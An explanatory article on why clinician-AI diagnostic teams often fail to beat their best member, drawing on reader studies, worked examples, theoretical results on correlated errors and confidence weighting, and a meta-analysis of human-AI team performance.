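# Why human-AI diagnostic teams often fail to outperform their best member

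## What it means for a diagnostic team to beat its best member

A human-AI diagnostic team consists of a clinician and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that assess the same patient, usually with the clinician giving the final answer. The AI may be a program that scores a scan for signs of cancer, or a language model that reads a case history and proposes diagnoses. The clinician usually improves with the AI's help but often ends up less accurate than the AI alone, even though two judges who make different mistakes should in principle do better together than either does alone.

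In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 61 doctors read scans from 360 men, with and without an AI system that had already outperformed a large pool of readers. On a score that runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the doctors reached 0.882 on their own and 0.916 with the AI, while the AI alone reached 0.947. The doctors could see the AI's output, so they would have matched its score by copying it.

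### Measures, reader studies and arrangements

That score is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. It measures ranking, so it doesn't require a cut-off between "disease" and "no disease". But a doctor deciding on a biopsy needs a cut-off, and its results are measured by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the judge correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the judge correctly clears. Flagging patients more readily raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

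A judge can rank patients well and still give misleading numbers. An AI is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the disease occurs. For example, 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of disease should have it. The AI scores in the prostate study were ranks, not probabilities. Twilt and colleagues set the scale from 1 to 10 so that each score covered a tenth of a separate sample of 420 scans. A score of 7 meant that the scan would fall in the seventh tenth of that sample, counting from the least suspicious, and a doctor who read it as a 70% chance of cancer would have been mistaken. Calibration matters to a team because a doctor deciding whether to overrule the AI needs to know how likely it is to be right about that patient.

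Much of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret stored cases with and without AI, and researchers score their answers against a reference diagnosis. In the prostate study, each doctor read half of the assigned scans with the AI and half without, waited four weeks to let memories fade, then reread them all with the conditions swapped. This design directly compares the same doctor's performance on the same scans. But it also takes doctors away from their ordinary work, and Twilt and colleagues caution that the study's online workstation may have affected performance.

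Clinicians and AI systems can share the work in several ways, four of which are described below. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, distinguishes the first two by their timing. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the first, third and fourth.

- AI shown during reading: marks or scores appear while the clinician examines the image, as in the prostate study.
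- AI shown after a first reading: the clinician forms an opinion, then sees the AI's and may revise.
- AI as one of two readers: the AI and a clinician each give a verdict, and usually another clinician settles disagreements.
- AI sorting cases beforehand: the AI's score determines how many people, if any, will read each case.

However the team is arranged, it achieves augmentation if it performs better than the clinician alone. It achieves complementarity, which some papers call synergy, if it performs better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Complementarity therefore requires the team to beat its best member, meaning whichever of the two does better alone on the same cases and the same measure. The prostate team achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

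### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases, and the only possible answers are disease and no disease. Both are right on 700 cases, only the AI on 150, only the doctor on 80, and neither on 70. The AI alone scores 850 and the doctor alone 780, so the AI is the best member. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 930.

Assume that the team accepts any answer on which the doctor and the AI agree. It can then gain or lose only on the 230 cases where they disagree. Let r be the share of the 80 cases on which the team sides with the doctor, who is right. Let f be the share of the 150 cases on which it sides with the doctor, who is wrong. Starting from the AI's 850, the team gains a case for each good override and loses one for each bad override:

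team score = 850 + 80r − 150f

The team beats the AI only if 80r is larger than 150f, which means r must be more than 1.875 times f. In a hypothetical example, Team A has r = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and Team B has r = 0.8 and f = 0.6.

| Correct answers | Cases | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team A | Team B | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
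| Only the AI right | 150 | 0 | 150 | 105 | 60 | 150 |
| Only the doctor right | 80 | 80 | 0 | 72 | 64 | 80 |
| Neither right | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 850 | 877 | 824 | 930 |

When the AI is wrong and Team B's doctor is right, the team keeps the right answer four times out of five. The team is still less accurate than the AI, because cases where only the AI is right are almost twice as common, and the doctor overrides the AI in most of those too. A team outperforms the AI only if more than half of its overrides are right. Team B overrides the AI 154 times and is right 64 times, while Team A overrides it 117 times and is right 72 times.

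A doctor cannot meet the condition just by being stubborn. If the doctor insists on a first opinion equally often whether it is right or wrong, r equals f, and the team falls below 850 if the doctor insists at all. Even if the doctor catches every one of the AI's mistakes (r = 1), the team still falls below 850 when f is above 0.53.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general form of this rule and applies it to seven sets of clinical data. In all seven, the clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer, so both r and f can be calculated. In one data set, doctors rated short endoscopy videos for possible bleeding with advice from a simulated AI, and the results look much like Team B's. The doctor and the AI were both right in 3,272 readings, only the AI was right in 1,025, only the doctor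 in 485, and neither in 367. The doctors kept their answer in 85% of the readings where only they had been right and in 63% of those where only the AI had been right. They scored 73% unaided and 78% with advice, while the AI scored 83%.

In one success from the same collection, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. They scored 77% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 80%. The doctors were the best member here, so the team gained when a doctor rightly switched to the AI's answer, which happened 827 times, and lost when a doctor wrongly switched, which happened 540 times. The doctors also moved to the right answer in 245 readings where both they and the AI had been wrong, and abandoned 173 right answers on which both had agreed. The perfect chooser's 930 is therefore a ceiling only for a team that sticks to its members' original answers.

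These quantities also have names in research on reliance, meaning how far people follow an AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "relative self-reliance" for r and "relative AI-reliance" for 1 − f, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The remainder, 1 − r, measures overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement was right. Calculating these ratios requires a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. Many studies that show the AI's marks on the screen from the start have no such record for that reading.

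### The choice of baseline

A study that compares clinicians with AI against clinicians without it can detect only augmentation. Team B would look like a success in such a study because it made 44 more correct diagnoses per thousand than the doctor alone, even though it made 26 fewer than the AI alone. Studies often omit the comparison with the AI alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. In the breast-screening review by Sossavi and colleagues, four of thirteen papers reported this.

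Regulation helps to explain this. Under the US rules that the FDA guidance covers, manufacturers of software that marks suspicious spots on certain images, including mammograms, must show augmentation, meaning that the software improves readers' performance. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinical AI should be judged by whether physicians perform better with it than without it, since its role is to support them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recommends comparing the AI alone, people alone, and people with AI.

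Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) take a middle position in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled experiments and found augmentation but not complementarity on average. They accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, they point out, people have a reason to use the human or the AI alone if either outperforms the combination. For a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge and is deciding whether to buy a particular tool, comparing doctors with and without the tool may well be enough. But that comparison doesn't show how much of the AI's accuracy is lost before the final diagnosis, so the hospital can't tell from it whether a different arrangement, still with a doctor in charge, might be worth trying.

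In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define complementarity as a team error lower than the smaller of the two members' errors, and list the limits of this standard. Two poor judges can meet it by doing slightly better together than the better one does alone. In the worked example, a score of 851 would count just as 930 would, even if getting the extra case right took hours of a doctor's time. Researchers can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers, so it gives a doctor no direct guidance about whom to believe on the next case.

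### When sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions

The worked example counts every error equally, but patients and hospitals consider some errors worse than others. A team that misses more disease than its best member but raises fewer false alarms may be better or worse overall, depending on how serious each kind of error is.

In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read abdominal X-rays of 158 young children for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The AI alone had a sensitivity and a specificity of 81.7% each. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 49.7% and a specificity of 77.1% on their own, and 47.6% and 93.0% with the AI. The team was therefore much better than the AI at ruling out the condition but much worse at detecting it. Since 31% of the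 children in this sample had the condition, these rates mean the AI was right in about 82% of cases and the team in 79%. If only 10% of children had it and the rates stayed the same, the AI would still be right in 82% of cases, but the team would be right in 88%.

Even that second comparison does not show that the team is better. If 100 of 1,000 children had a blocked bowel, the team would miss about 34 more of them than the AI alone, but it would send about 102 fewer healthy children for an unnecessary ultrasound scan. The AI alone is therefore the better choice if missing one blocked bowel is worse than doing three unnecessary scans.

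Which member is best can also depend on the measure. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, a reader study of strokes that are hard to see on brain scans, the AI alone had the highest sensitivity (94.1%, against 90.6% for the team and 74.6% for unaided readers). The unaided readers had the highest specificity (88.8%, against 84.0% for the team and 50.0% for the AI). The team fell short of its best member on each of these measures, but it beat both members on the share of correct readings (88%, against 80% for the AI and 79% for the readers). A claim of complementarity therefore means little without a stated measure, which researchers should preferably choose before seeing the results.

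### The reference diagnosis

All these scores depend on knowing the correct diagnosis. The most convincing way to establish it is with a different, better test. Lee and colleagues scored X-ray readings against ultrasound, whose sensitivity and specificity for the bowel condition both exceed 97%.

Twilt and colleagues counted 61 of their 360 patients as free of significant cancer without a biopsy, after at least three years of follow-up. Doctors had also used radiologists' original readings to help decide whom to biopsy. If those radiologists missed a cancer that the AI flagged, the study could therefore have counted the AI's finding as a false alarm, unless a later test found the cancer.

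The reference is often the opinion of a panel of experts who looked at the same images. The panel may have more experience and time than the readers being tested, but it cannot see anything the images don't show. Its mistakes matter most when the doctor and the AI disagree. If there are only two possible answers, a wrong label in such a case scores the wrong answer as correct and the right one as an error.

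Suppose that the panel in the worked example had mislabelled 36 of the 150 cases on which only the AI seemed to be right. The true scores would be 814 for the AI and 816 for the doctor, making the doctor the best member. Errors in 3.6% of the labels would be enough to change which member was best, provided that they all favoured the AI. That could happen if the AI had been trained on labels from similar panels and had learned to make the same mistakes, or if the doctor knew something about the patients that the panel did not.

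Fracture research weakly suggests that the choice of reference can affect whether AI or a radiologist appears more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, covers five studies of AI working alone on X-rays for fractures. Each study used either expert consensus or a CT scan (a more detailed, three-dimensional X-ray) as the reference. The radiologist did better in the study that used CT, but the five studies also differed in their patients and algorithms, so this result cannot show that the reference made the difference.

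## What the mathematics promises, and on what conditions

In the example with 1,000 cases, the AI alone got 850 right, and someone who always knew whom to believe would have got 930. No real team always knows this. Theorists have worked out how much of the gap a team can close with less knowledge. Some prove that a second opinion never hurts, and others that almost any fixed way of combining two opinions sometimes does worse than the weaker member. Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions about what the team knows.

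### An ideal reasoner never loses by seeing more

The most favourable result applies to someone who uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, and who knows the joint distribution of the two opinions and the disease. The joint distribution is how often each combination occurs, such as the doctor suspecting cancer, the AI not suspecting it, and the patient having it. On average, this person cannot do worse by seeing the AI's opinion as well as the doctor's, because they can ignore it. The same is true of adding the doctor's opinion to the AI's. The ideal team is therefore at least as good as its best member, and it is strictly better if each opinion would sometimes change the best decision based on the other alone.

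*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a very large gain. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, the doctor flags 700 sick people and 9,990 healthy ones, so a person the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI makes its mistakes independently of the doctor, it also flags 490 of those 700 sick people but only about 100 of the 9,990 healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, it is justified only when both the doctor and the AI flag the patient.

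The 83% figure assumes that the AI's false alarms are independent of the doctor's. If the AI instead repeats a fifth of the doctor's false alarms, perhaps because the same harmless shadow misleads both, then 1,998 healthy people have two flags, and a person with two flags has only a 20% chance of disease. If the AI flags exactly the same people as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed independence would believe 83% in all three situations. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though both judges drew on some of the same information.

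Amin and colleagues split the effect of an AI's advice into two parts:

gain over the doctor alone = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is what an ideal reasoner would gain from the AI's opinion. The loss from misuse is how far the doctor's actual decisions are from the ideal ones. When the loss exceeds the value, the doctor does better without the AI. The equation is exact for squared error and some related measures.

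A small example, loosely based on their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor's opinion is the average of ten equally informative cues, an AI's is the average of four, and nobody knows anything else about the patient. If the doctor's average squared error is 100, the AI's is 250. The doctor weights each opinion by its reliability but treats the two as independent, so she counts every shared cue twice. If they share no cues, the error falls to 71. If they share two, it falls to 92, although an ideal reasoner would reach 83. If the doctor already has all four of the AI's cues, the error rises to 112. The AI is equally accurate in all three cases, so whether it helps depends on how many cues it shares with the doctor.

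Amin and colleagues argue that the share of overlapping cues depends mainly on the field. Newer AI models pick up more cues, but from the same pool, so the proportion that doctors already have stays about the same. In their model, if AI keeps improving and doctors keep ignoring the overlap, the AI alone eventually outperforms the team.

### Votes and correlated errors

A much older guarantee, proved by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, requires no knowledge of joint distributions. If voters are equally reliable, are each right more than half the time and err independently, a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. For example, if three doctors err independently and are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, their majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

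A doctor and an AI have two votes between them, so there is no majority when they disagree. If they settle disagreements by flipping a coin, they get the average of their separate scores, which in the 1,000-case example is 815, worse than the AI alone. To do better, the pair needs a third reader or some indication of whom to believe.

The example also departs from Condorcet's assumption of independence. The doctor was wrong on 220 cases and the AI on 150. With independent errors, both would be wrong on 22% of 15% of the cases, which is 33, but in fact both were wrong on 70. The error correlation expresses this on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases:

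error correlation = (0.070 − 0.220 × 0.150) / √(0.220 × 0.780 × 0.150 × 0.850) ≈ 0.25

With the two accuracies held fixed, the error correlation determines the perfect chooser's score. The chooser gets 967 cases right at a correlation of 0 and 930 at 0.25. At 0.79, the AI errs only on cases the doctor also gets wrong, so the chooser scores 850, the same as the AI alone. The perfect chooser's score is the ceiling for any team that chooses between the two answers, and how close a team comes to it depends on how well it chooses.

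### Confidence as a guide to whom to believe

People often settle a disagreement by asking who is more certain. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested pairs of people on a simple visual task. Partners who were nearly equally good at the task did better together than the better one did alone, provided they could talk freely, even without being told whether their decisions were right. When one partner was much better than the other, the pair did worse than the better partner alone.

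A simple model accounts for both findings. Let s₁ and s₂ measure how sharply each person can distinguish the signals. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the model's formula for the pair:

pair's sharpness = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sharp partners are together 41% sharper than either alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner is more than 41% as sharp as the stronger one. If the weaker partner is 30% as sharp, the pair is 8% less sharp than its better member.

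The loss arises because each partner reports only a level of confidence, meaning the strength of an impression relative to its noise, and the pair weights both reports equally. The weaker partner's report contains as much noise as the stronger partner's but less signal, so including it can make the pair less accurate than the stronger partner alone. If the partners knew how reliable each of them was and their errors were independent, they could weight the reports accordingly and would never do worse than the better partner.

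*Does interaction matter?* tested an even simpler rule, which takes the more confident person's answer without any discussion. The rule did as well as discussion when the partners were about equally reliable, but worse when they were not. These experiments paired people with other people. Confidence is harder to compare between a doctor and an AI, because a doctor's "fairly sure" and a program's 0.83 are on different scales.

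In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) dealt with that difficulty by combining judgements with a statistical model. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs of animals and everyday objects into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers from the 2010s sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for each category. The statistical model learned from photographs with known answers how people and classifiers each expressed confidence and how far their judgements were correlated. It then combined a person's answer with a classifier's on other photographs.

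On the least distorted photographs, the estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. These correlations are between underlying confidence scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.25 above. A person combined with a classifier was often more accurate than two people or two classifiers, even when the added member was the less accurate one. Steyvers and colleagues reserve "complementarity" for teams that beat both two-person and two-classifier pairs, which is harder than beating the best single member. Teams met this standard only if the person and the classifier were similarly accurate.

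Confidence helped considerably. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the two judges' answers gave the right result 64% of the time. Adding their confidence scores and a record of each judge's typical mistakes raised this to 75%.

Their formula for a person and a classifier can be rearranged to show what correlation costs. Let a be the stronger judge's ability to tell the right category from the wrong ones, b the weaker judge's, and ρ the correlation between them:

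(team's ability)² = a² + (b − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is never negative, so a team that knows all three numbers never falls below its best member. If a = 1 and b = 0.8, the team gains 9% at a correlation of 0.4, only 1% at 0.7 and nothing at 0.8. Above 0.8 the team can gain again, because the weaker judge's opinion becomes a good indicator of the stronger judge's noise. To get this gain, the team would have to treat the weaker judge's opinion as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Few clinicians would do that, and it would reduce the team's accuracy if they had overestimated the correlation.

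No person in this experiment saw a classifier's answer, so the result shows that the two sets of answers together contained enough information to outperform either set alone, but not that a person looking at both would have extracted it.

### Who is better at which cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out which patterns of error leave any room for complementarity. They divide cases into types, such as sharp and blurred scans, and assume that within each type the team's average error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. Under that assumption, they prove that complementarity is impossible in each of these situations:

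- One member is at least as good as the other in every type of case.
- Neither member's error rate varies between types.
- The team gives the doctor's opinion the same weight in every type.

In their illustration, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the patient records are split evenly between two types. The numbers below are average errors, measured in grades.

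| Type of record | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The team beats the algorithm here because it gives more weight to whichever member is better at each type. The contrast between the types must also be large enough. Suppose the doctor's errors are 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The averages are unchanged, but the same weights now give the team an error of 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm's.

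A team can still gain when both members find the same type of case harder, such as blurred scans, as long as the doctor is better at some types and the algorithm at others. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor's error is 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on type 1, but the team still reaches an error of 0.45.

Their general condition for complementarity, when the algorithm is the better member overall, amounts to this:

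average of [weight on doctor × (doctor's error − algorithm's error)] < 0

If each of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example counts as its own type, the condition becomes 150f − 80r < 0, which is the rule that 80r must exceed 150f.

The team in the table beats both of its members overall, but its error on type 2 is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the unaided doctor. Donahue and colleagues prove that no team that beats both members can improve on the unaided doctor in every type of case. If the types correspond to groups of patients, at least one group gains nothing from the AI.

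These impossibility results still allow complementarity when an AI is more accurate than doctors in every age group, because the doctor and the AI may be right about different patients of the same age. In the 1,000-case example, Team A beat both members even though the AI was better overall, so treating all 1,000 cases as one type would violate the assumption that the team's error lies between its members' errors. Numerical estimates can violate it too. For example, if the true grade is 3, the doctor says 2 and the algorithm gives 4, their average is exactly right.

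Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no procedure that always picks one of its members' answers can achieve complementarity. Ferrario defines complementarity as beating whichever member did better on each individual case, which in the example means beating the perfect chooser's 930. The proof therefore doesn't rule out beating the best member overall.

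### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that when a doctor and an AI disagree, their two probabilities are not enough to settle the disagreement, even if both are well calibrated. Calibrated probabilities therefore cannot replace records of who is better at which cases.

Their theorem covers two or more judges who each give a calibrated probability of disease and who, working alone, would answer "disease" whenever it exceeds 50%. It uses three definitions:

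- A **collaboration strategy** is a fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a single answer, "disease" or "healthy". The same probabilities always produce the same answer.
- A strategy is **reliable** if, in every possible population of patients, it is right at least as often as the least accurate judge.
- A strategy is **non-collaborative** if it always gives the same judge's answer. It may use any fixed answer when that judge's probability is exactly 50%, and it may do anything when some judge gives exactly 0% or 100%.

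The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. This means that any rule that really combines the judges' opinions will, in some population, do worse than the worst judge.

A population of 90 patients shows how this can happen with two sensible-looking rules.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Diseased | Doctor right | AI right | Average of the two right | "Healthy" if they disagree, right |
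|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 30% | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 30% | 80% | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 in all | | | 62 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 78 |

Both judges are calibrated. The doctor gives 80% to 70 patients, of whom 56 have the disease, and 30% to 20 patients, of whom 6 have it. The same is true of the AI, and each judge alone diagnoses 70 patients correctly. When they disagree, the average of their probabilities is 55%, so a team that averages answers "disease". A team that follows the more confident judge also answers "disease", because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. Both teams diagnose 62 patients correctly, eight fewer than either judge alone.

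The doctor's 80% is an accurate average over 50 patients who all have the disease and 20 patients of whom only 30% do. The AI's opinion separates these two groups, so the 80% no longer applies to a patient once that opinion is known. Someone with records of both opinions and the eventual diagnoses would see that only 12 of the 40 patients on whom the doctor and the AI disagreed were ill, and so would answer "healthy" in every dispute and get 78 right.

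The doctor and the AI in this example are never wrong about the same patient. Their error correlation is −0.29, the lowest possible given their accuracy, and someone who always chose the correct answer when they disagreed would get all 90 patients right. A team whose members make very different errors can therefore still do worse than its best member if it combines their judgments in the wrong way.

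The result also depends on how performance is measured. Averaging cuts the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.171 for either judge alone to 0.143, but it also reduces the number of correct answers. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is always reliable, in their sense, under squared error. It is therefore better suited to a team that must report a probability than to one that must answer yes or no.

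### How the proof works

Take any rule that does not simply follow one judge. For some pair of probabilities it must overrule the doctor, and for some pair it must overrule the AI. Suppose it overrules the doctor by answering "healthy" when the doctor gives 80% and the AI gives 30%. Peng and colleagues' construction then requires three groups of patients, which could have these sizes:

- 12 diseased patients to whom the doctor gives 80% and the AI 30%.
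- 3 healthy patients whom the doctor can't tell apart from those 12, and so also gives 80%, but whom the AI knows to be healthy.
- 28 healthy patients whom the AI can't tell apart from the 12, and so also gives 30%, but whom the doctor knows to be healthy.

The doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of disease, and 12 of them are ill. The AI gives 40 patients a 30% chance, and 12 of them are ill, so both judges are calibrated. The doctor diagnoses 40 of the 43 patients correctly, and the AI 31. The rule is wrong about all 12 diseased patients, so it diagnoses at most 31 correctly, which is worse than the doctor and no better than the AI.

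Applying the same construction to a pair of probabilities at which the rule overrules the AI gives a population in which the rule does worse than the AI and no better than the doctor. Mixing the two populations in equal parts leaves the doctor and the AI calibrated and makes the rule worse than both.

### The exception for certainty

Under the theorem, the only safe way for a team to collaborate is to follow one member by default and let a second member overrule the first only when that second member is certain. This is safe because a calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right.

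Even an AI that is nearly certain can be wrong every time it overrules the doctor. Suppose that an AI gives a 99% chance of disease to 1,000 patients, of whom 990 have it. If the ten healthy patients are exactly those the doctor considers healthy, the AI is wrong in all ten cases where the two disagree. A perfect record doesn't prove that a doctor or AI is never wrong either, because one that has made no mistakes in 1,000 cases could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%.

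The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often averaging fails in practice. It also applies only to rules that use the probabilities alone. A doctor who looks at the scan again after a disagreement may find evidence that neither probability reflected. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which methods of combining opinions have guarantees. One is independence, which nobody can ensure between a doctor and an AI. The other is learning from records of both opinions and the outcomes, as in learned deferral rules, which send each case to the doctor or to the AI.

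### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A hospital that has just installed an AI has no such records. It can quickly find out how often the AI agrees with its doctors, but they may agree because both diagnose correctly or because both make the same mistakes.

The main model in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) describes a person estimating a quantity with help from an AI. The person knows how reliable their own estimate is and how it relates to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimate follows the truth. If they knew that too, any information in the AI's estimate that their own lacked would reduce their expected error. Without that knowledge, they can still be sure of a gain if the AI's estimate has at least some minimum relationship to the truth and the two estimates' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

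When the errors may be positively correlated, a sure gain requires that

shared error < AI's minimum relationship to the truth × share of the person's signal that is noise

Here "shared error" is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own error and the AI's, and the AI's relationship to the truth is also a covariance. An expert whose judgements contain little noise can therefore tolerate very little shared error. The guarantee covers only augmentation, because Byun and Wilder compare the combination with the person alone.

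They also measured how the errors of GPT-5, a language model from 2025, correlate with those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the predicted results of 43 social-science experiments. Part of the 0.96 may be unavoidable, because when an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, all forecasters err in the same direction. They then tried prompts intended to make the model's errors differ from people's. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task, contrarian reasoning about the social-science experiments, produced a negative correlation (−0.34). Combining those predictions with the human ones cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. These were forecasts, not diagnoses, but they show that a capable model can make much the same errors as people.

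### A proposed threshold for error correlation

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a threshold for error correlation above which no rule based on the two members' answers and confidence could beat the better member. Such a threshold would help a hospital judge whether its team could succeed.

Guo and colleagues' formula does not match their explanation of it. For two members with the same accuracy a, the formula reduces to a² / (1 − a), which is 3.2 when both are right 80% of the time. No correlation can exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 would exclude nothing, but the text gives 0.8 for this case. They also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, although both versions of the threshold rise with accuracy, which would make it easier. A footnote restricts the exact formula to judges whose accuracy is close to chance, which would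 exclude most useful diagnosticians.

The impossibility theorem has a similar problem. Under the theorem, the best achievable gain above the threshold is negative, yet Guo and colleagues themselves point out that always following the better member gives a gain of exactly zero. The theorem also conflicts with Steyvers and colleagues' formula, in which two equally able judges gain from combining their confidence at any correlation below 1. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy on Steyvers and colleagues' photographs, but leave the full derivations to an extended version of the paper. The good fit to those data doesn't resolve the contradictions, and a hospital cannot use the threshold to determine whether its own team could succeed.

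### What a clinical team would need

A clinical team can outperform its best member only if its members make different errors. A doctor who has examined the patient has evidence that an AI reading only the scan lacks, but a radiologist who sees only that scan can contribute only by reading it differently. The AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it will add, because a more accurate version may have improved only at detecting what the doctor already sees. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring the added value directly by calculating how much the AI's prediction could improve decisions beyond what human judgement alone achieves, both across all cases and for a single case.

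The team also has to know who tends to be right in which disputes, and that takes many records. In the 1,000-case example, the doctor and the AI disagree 230 times. If a hospital divides those disputes evenly among ten kinds of finding, it has 23 of each. Suppose the doctor was right in 14 of the 23 disputes about one kind of finding. The doctor's true success rate in such disputes could plausibly be from about 41% to 78%, so the hospital still wouldn't know whom to believe. It would also need a trustworthy final diagnosis for every disputed case, and it might have to start collecting records again after an update to the AI.

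Even with good records, the doctor must give each opinion the right weight in the case at hand, and experiments have measured how far radiologists depart from that weighting. The right weight can be counterintuitive. Among the 90 patients, the best response to any disagreement is to answer "healthy", even for a doctor whose own calibrated estimate is an 80% chance of disease, but a doctor who has never seen the records has no reason to answer that way.

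## Pooled results from experiments across many fields

The main evidence on whether real teams outperform their best member comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions or used several measures, giving 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from recognising skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews.

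### The size of the gain and the shortfall

Vaccaro and colleagues put all the results on one scale, Hedges' g. It is the team's average score minus the comparison score, divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' scores, with a slight correction for small samples. A positive g means the team did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

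On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but 0.23 standard deviations lower than their best member (0.07 to 0.39). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team would be 6.4 points more accurate than the person alone and 2.3 points less accurate than the best member. The average experiment therefore found augmentation (the team outperformed the person alone) but not complementarity (the team outperforming its best member).

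The average team did not necessarily do worse than the AI. In the supplement to their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated an effect of +0.30 in favor of teams over the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The AI was the best member in 249 comparisons and the person was in the other 121, so always using the AI would also have fallen short of the best member in many experiments.

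Results also vary widely around the average. About 97.7% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments, not chance in who took part. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average shortfall. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero, meaning the team beats its best member. Similarly, among the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the team beat its best member in 140 (44%) and fell short in the other 175.

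The average is fairly stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured particular results on complementarity, but did find signs of a preference for studies in which the team beat the person alone, so the +0.64 may be too high.

### Which member is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues then tested which features of an experiment went with better or worse results. The table gives the most relevant ones.

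| Comparisons | Number | Team against best member (95% interval) | Team against person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | +0.40 |
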